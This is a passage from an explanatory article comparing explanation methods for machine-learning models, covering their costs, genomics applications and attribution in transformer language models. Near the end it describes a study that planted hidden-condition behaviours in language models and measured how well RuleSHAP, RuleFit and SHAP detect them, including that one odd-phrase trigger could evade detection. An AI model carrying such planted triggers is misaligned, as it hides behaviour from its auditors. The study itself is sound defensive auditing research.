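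An explanation's format can matter more than the method behind it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compares SHAP with Occlusion-1, which measures the effect of removing one feature at a time and would give the fever its −3. Members of the public and medical students reported understanding Occlusion-1 better and trusting it more. Most of this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for format, and they suspect that people preferred text. If someone prefers a written rule to a SHAP chart, the reason may therefore be the format rather than the method.

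### Attributions and rules for the same model

Hase and Bansal, Cau and Spano, and Orlowska all gave people both attributions and rules or trees for the same model, but none of them used RuleMatrix. Anchors and Orlowska's trees explain one prediction at a time, so these studies don't show how a list of rules for the whole model compares with LIME or SHAP. In Hase and Bansal's study, the four combined explanations had no clear effect, which gives little reason to think that showing both kinds together is better.

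*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for a whole random forest model with LIME and two versions of SHAP. Its display showed the effect each method assigned to each range of a feature's values. On German credit data, LIME and both versions of SHAP agreed about the effect of an applicant's other instalment plans, but the rules indicated the opposite effect. A user with only one of these methods would not have known that the explanation was in doubt.

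Three specialists tried the display on a model that classified cloud data. All three agreed that they could identify the features behind the predictions and that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The meteorologist, who knew least about explanation methods, found it hard to connect the rules with the attributions.

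Part of the difficulty may come from how XALIGN shows rules. It draws a square whose size depends on how many rules use a range of values, instead of printing the rules in full. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues note that a large square doesn't necessarily mean a large effect, because many of those rules may apply to very few cases. The study had three participants and no comparison group, so it can suggest problems to fix but can't measure a benefit.

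### DeepLIFT's readers

None of these independent studies included DeepLIFT, and their results have little bearing on it. Its users are usually researchers looking for patterns in data, such as motifs in DNA. A biologist needs to know whether the pattern DeepLIFT highlights is real, which she can test in a laboratory. She doesn't need to guess the network's answer for the next sequence, because she can run the network.

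## Cost, access and the models each tool can handle

DeepLIFT needs access to the inside of the network, which its users usually have because they trained it themselves. Someone who can only send inputs to another company's model can't use DeepLIFT, but can use LIME, RuleMatrix or Kernel SHAP. These three need only the model's outputs, but may have to run it thousands of times.

### What each tool has to run

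| Tool | Access needed | Work | What the work explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs | 5,000 model runs by default | One prediction |
| Exact SHAP | Outputs and background data | Up to 2^M runs per background example | One prediction |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs and background data | One run per sampled set, per background example | One prediction |
| DeepLIFT | Weights and every neuron's output | One backward pass per reference, plus the forward runs | One prediction |
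| RuleMatrix | Predicted classes and training data | One run per artificial case, then rule learning | The whole model |

Exact SHAP evaluates every subset of the features, so each extra feature doubles the work. Twenty features have 2^20 = 1,048,576 subsets. If the model takes a thousandth of a second per run, explaining one prediction takes about 17 minutes with one background example and 29 hours with 100. A twenty-first feature raises the 29 hours to 58. On the same model, LIME's 5,000 runs take five seconds, and DeepLIFT with 100 references should take less than one second.

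### The original timings

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a laptop to explain predictions from a random forest of 1,000 trees. Each explanation used 5,000 altered copies of the input and took under three seconds. Explaining a prediction from Inception, an image network, took about ten minutes. If that also used 5,000 copies, each run took about 0.12 seconds. LIME's running time depends on the model's speed and the number of copies, but not on the size of the training data. A modern graphics processor can run many copies at once, so the ten-minute figure is now mainly of historical interest.

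In tests by Ming and colleagues, RuleMatrix took up to three minutes on a PC to learn 40 rules from 7,000 artificial cases with 20 features. Generating the cases took less than a second, and mining the candidate rules took less than ten seconds. The search for the best rule list took more than two minutes, so a faster neural network would have saved little time. With 200,000 cases and 14 features, the search took about half an hour on a server.

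RuleMatrix takes three minutes to run, and the user only has to run it again if somebody retrains the network. LIME could explain about 60 predictions in that time, at three seconds each, so RuleMatrix is faster for anyone who wants to look at more than that. This comparison is rough because the timings come from different models and computers.

RuleMatrix works with any classifier. Ming and colleagues also tried it on support vector machines, which separate classes with a boundary that can be curved, and the rule lists matched these models' predictions in 90% to 97% of cases. RuleMatrix explains only class predictions, so they had to sort the ring counts in the abalone data, which indicate each animal's age, into four groups. They also warn that the rule learner doesn't work well with an arbitrary number of classes.

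### DeepLIFT in regulatory genomics

DeepLIFT is a standard tool in regulatory genomics, the study of how DNA controls which genes are active. Pampari and colleagues' network, ChromBPNet, reads 2,114 letters of DNA and predicts how often and where an enzyme will cut the middle 1,000. The enzyme mostly cuts DNA that is open to proteins, so the cuts show which stretches a cell may be using.

DeepLIFT scores each letter of a DNA sequence, and the program TF-MoDISco groups similar high-scoring stretches into motifs. DeepLIFT with 20 shuffled references takes 20 backward passes per sequence, while removing each letter in turn would take 2,114 runs of the model.

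The scores exposed a fault in the first version of the network, which had predicted the positions of cuts well partly by learning a quirk of the laboratory method. Pampari and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences twice, once for the predicted number of cuts and once for their predicted positions. The scores for the number of cuts highlighted motifs of well-known proteins. Many of the motifs for the positions matched no known protein, and the most prominent of these resembled the sequences that the enzyme used in that method prefers to cut.

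They corrected this by training a small second network on DNA that is mostly closed, where the enzyme's preferences account for most of the pattern. They checked its motifs to make sure it had not learned any protein's motif. ChromBPNet then learns only what this second network can't explain. As in the wolf and husky example, the explanations exposed a shortcut to people who could recognise it, although nobody had planted this one deliberately.

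In *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026) used the same method on a much larger scale. They measured 817,740 cells from 12 fetal organs, sorted them into 203 cell types, and trained five ChromBPNet networks for each type. They averaged the DeepLIFT scores over the five networks, so no score depended on a single training run.

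The networks that passed quality checks covered 189 cell types and yielded 6,362 motifs, which Liu and colleagues merged and filtered to 508. Of these, 493 make DNA more accessible and the rest reduce accessibility. Thirty-eight resemble nothing in existing databases. They also used the motifs as a quality check, dropping ten cell types whose networks had mostly learned simple, repetitive sequences.

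An existing database listed a stretch of DNA called mm101 as active in the heart. The new measurements suggested that it was active in the liver, in cells that develop into red blood cells, and stained mouse embryos confirmed this. DeepLIFT's scores highlighted two copies of the GATA motif within mm101, which makes sense because the protein GATA1 is essential for making red blood cells. The embryos did not confirm that these two motifs cause the activity.

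Some researchers use DeepLIFT and SHAP on the same network. In *UniChrom*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted which distant stretches of DNA touch each other inside the cell. They used DeepLIFT to score the DNA letters and the SHAP package's version of Deep SHAP to score other measurements, such as which proteins were bound nearby. Deep SHAP compared each case with 2,000 background examples, for a total of 1.49 million comparisons across the 745 test cases from one type of cell. This is feasible because each comparison takes only one backward pass.

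### A network with 100,000 inputs

Memory use can matter as much as running time when choosing a tool. In *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases*, Zhu, Ghose and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict eight diseases, including stroke and type 2 diabetes, from places where people's DNA differs. Even after they kept only the most informative of 13 million such variants, they had about 100,000 for each disease. They chose DeepLIFT because it was "substantially more memory-efficient than SHAP" for their model and data.

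Zhu and colleagues probably achieved part of the memory saving by comparing each person with a single reference, the average value of every variant, instead of the many background examples Deep SHAP normally uses. This reference has the same drawback as the "average person" in the sickness example, since nobody has the average number of copies of every variant.

LIME would have been impractical. One prediction took 57 milliseconds on a graphics processor and about 35 seconds on a single processor core. At those speeds, 5,000 altered copies would take almost five minutes per person on the graphics processor and two days on the single core. Running copies in batches would shorten this, but 5,000 copies would still be too few to estimate 100,000 separate weights reliably.

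DeepLIFT gave high scores to variants near *PITX2*, which has a well-established link to an irregular heartbeat, and *TCF7L2*, which has one to type 2 diabetes. For coronary artery disease, Zhu and colleagues compared DeepLIFT's ranking of variants with that of a standard statistical test. The correlation was 0.71 among variants that passed the usual strict threshold, but only about 0.03 among all variants with at least a weak link to the disease.

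The test looks at one variant at a time while the network combines them, so low agreement isn't necessarily a fault. But it makes a discovery hard to tell from noise. Zhu and colleagues note that DeepLIFT's false positive rate is unknown, and that correlated inputs and the choice of reference can affect its scores. They present the new genes as hypotheses to test.

### What attention changes

DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale rules don't cover some operations in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of signals from other tokens. The network computes both the weights and the signals from the input, then multiplies them.

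Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, giving 2. Gradient × input assigns 4 · 0.5 = 2 to the weight and 0.5 · 4 = 2 to the signal, for a total of 4, twice the output.

Normalisation layers cause the opposite problem. They keep a token's signals in a convenient range by dividing them by a measure of their overall size. If all the signals double, the divisor doubles too, so the result stays the same. The credits from gradient × input therefore add up to zero, however large the output is.

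*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of rules for these layers. Both extend layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a relative of DeepLIFT. The standard extension treats attention weights as constants, while the newer AttnLRP splits the credit for a product equally between its factors.

| Rule | Credit to the weight (0.5) | Credit to the signal (4) | Total |
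|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| LRP, weight held constant | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values, reference of zero | 1 | 1 | 2 |

AttnLRP's equal split and the 2016 DeepLIFT preprint's rule for products both match the Shapley values here. Holding the attention weight constant gives no credit for directing attention, so a word such as "not" would get no credit if it mattered only by changing which other words the network attended to. The standard extension for normalisation treats the divisor as a constant, which turns the layer into a simple rescaling and keeps the total correct. AttnLRP doesn't preserve the total everywhere, because it uses gradient × input for the softmax that produces the attention weights.

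These methods need about as many passes through the network as computing a gradient. The published AttnLRP software replaces the standard backward step for every layer, but Arras and colleagues found a simpler and faster way to get the same scores by modifying gradient × input. The rules still depend on the network's design. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) object in *LIG* that AttnLRP's rules need redesigning for each operation and layer, which adds work whenever the model changes.

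Suzuki and colleagues instead apply integrated gradients separately to the attention part of each layer and to the rest of the layer. This needs no special rules, but it again requires choosing a reference. In BERT, an older language model, the reference for the attention part largely determined how well the separate explanations matched an explanation of the whole layer, while the reference for the other part made little difference. The method traces how tokens influence one another within a layer, so it doesn't replace an attribution for the model's answer.

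Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried AttnLRP on real mistakes by small language models. They found the first token where an answer went wrong and a replacement token that would have corrected it. Then they explained the difference between the two tokens' logits, much as the DeepLIFT experiment compared the scores for an 8 and a 3.

| Task | Mistakes collected | Share suitable for analysis | Average length in tokens |
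|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| Programming | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

The method could handle prompts of more than 12,000 tokens, but only about 200 of the 926 mistakes had a clear wrong token and a replacement that led to a correct answer. Even among these, the scores were only sometimes informative. Tan and colleagues conclude that the method isn't universally applicable. Many mistakes in a long answer can't be traced to one token, so better propagation rules alone wouldn't solve the problem.

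### Long prompts for LIME and SHAP

LIME and Kernel SHAP don't need special rules for attention, but they require a lot of computation when prompts are long. To explain one answer to a 12,374-token prompt with 5,000 copies, each missing about half the text, a language model would have to process about 30 million tokens. The user also has to turn the answer into a number, and a common choice is the probability the model assigns to its original answer when part of the prompt is removed.

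The additive form of LIME and SHAP is another weakness. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". LIME and SHAP give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although the praise comes from the two words together. Earlier methods could score such combinations, but only for about 20 inputs, while SPEX handles about 1,000.

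It works by rewriting the model's output as a sum of separate effects, one for each set of inputs. For the sickness score, let A be +1 if the patient has a fever and −1 if not, and let B be the same for a cough. Then

f = 3 + 0.5A + 0.5B − 2AB

The last term, the interaction, is four times as large as either symptom's own term. Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness by R², which is how well an explanation fits the model's outputs when inputs are missing at random. The best weighted sum has an R² of 0.11 over the four possible patients. SHAP's explanation, which starts at 0 and adds 1 for each symptom, has an R² of −0.78, which is worse than always guessing the average score. Adding the interaction to the best weighted sum raises R² to 1.

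A 1,000-word text has 2^1000 such terms, but in practice only a few are large. SPEX chooses which words to hide so that the terms fall into groups, most of which contain at most one large term. It then changes which words are hidden in a planned way and records whether each group's total changes sign. The pattern of sign changes identifies the words in the large term, the way an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal.

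SPEX needs about 25,000 model runs for 100 words and only about 38,000 for 1,000, according to Kang and colleagues' formula. Checking every combination of up to five words in a 100-word text would mean considering 79 million combinations. On long inputs, SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each feature separately.

Tens of thousands of runs are still too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed in *ProxySPEX* that when a large set of words matters, its smaller subsets usually matter too. Decision trees find such patterns well because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, trains a collection of trees to predict the language model's outputs, and calculates the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to represent what the trees had learned.

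ProxySPEX was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. It was only about three times as fast on a small text model and five times as fast on a model that matches images with captions, because training the trees also takes time. On four data sets with up to 512 inputs, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso, which is close to LIME without its kernel. Butler and colleagues left out SHAP because its R² had been below zero in the earlier tests. As with the sickness score, SHAP must match the model's output when everything is present and when everything is absent, but the test uses inputs with about half the words missing.

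SPEX's interactions also agreed with people's notes on which sentences were needed to answer a question. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this evidence because people marked a simple list of passages, while SPEX reports combinations. The paper also says that SPEX should work on many models, but researchers have tested it on only a handful of data sets.

One way to reduce computation is to change the value function. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) defines the value of a set of tokens by the attention weights, scaled by how strongly each weight affects the output. These numbers come from inside the network, so it doesn't have to be run again for every set. In the simplest of the paper's three versions, a set's value is the sum of its tokens' scores, so each token's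 Shapley value equals its own score and the Shapley calculation adds no information.

Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that the results describe the model only to the extent that the attention-based values reflect its real behaviour. Their method also sets negative effects to zero, so it can't show that a word counted against the answer.

### Rules for a language model

RuleMatrix needs every case to have the same columns, but prompts have no fixed columns. Position 7 might hold "fever" in one prompt and "the" in the next, so a rule about position 7 would be meaningless. Ming and colleagues saw a similar difficulty with images and speech.

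A method called RuleSHAP avoids this by describing each input with a set of meaningful dimensions. It uses SHAP to find the dimensions that matter most, then learns rules that favour them. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) describes a test in which experimenters made language models behave in a particular way whenever the input met a hidden condition. The table compares RuleSHAP with RuleFit, an older rule learner, and with SHAP alone. A score of 1 would mean that the correct answer always came first.

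| Hidden condition | RuleFit | SHAP alone | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one dimension | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| On several dimensions at once | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Non-convex, such as "very low or very high" | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

SHAP had an easier task because it only had to rank the right dimensions, not state the rule. RuleSHAP still did better, especially when the condition combined several dimensions. But RuleSHAP can only find conditions that the chosen dimensions can express, so it could miss a behaviour triggered by one odd phrase.

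RuleSHAP also produced 12% fewer rules than RuleFit, but it still produced 7,757 across all the models and conditions. That is too many to read, so an auditor depends on the ranking to put the right rule near the top.
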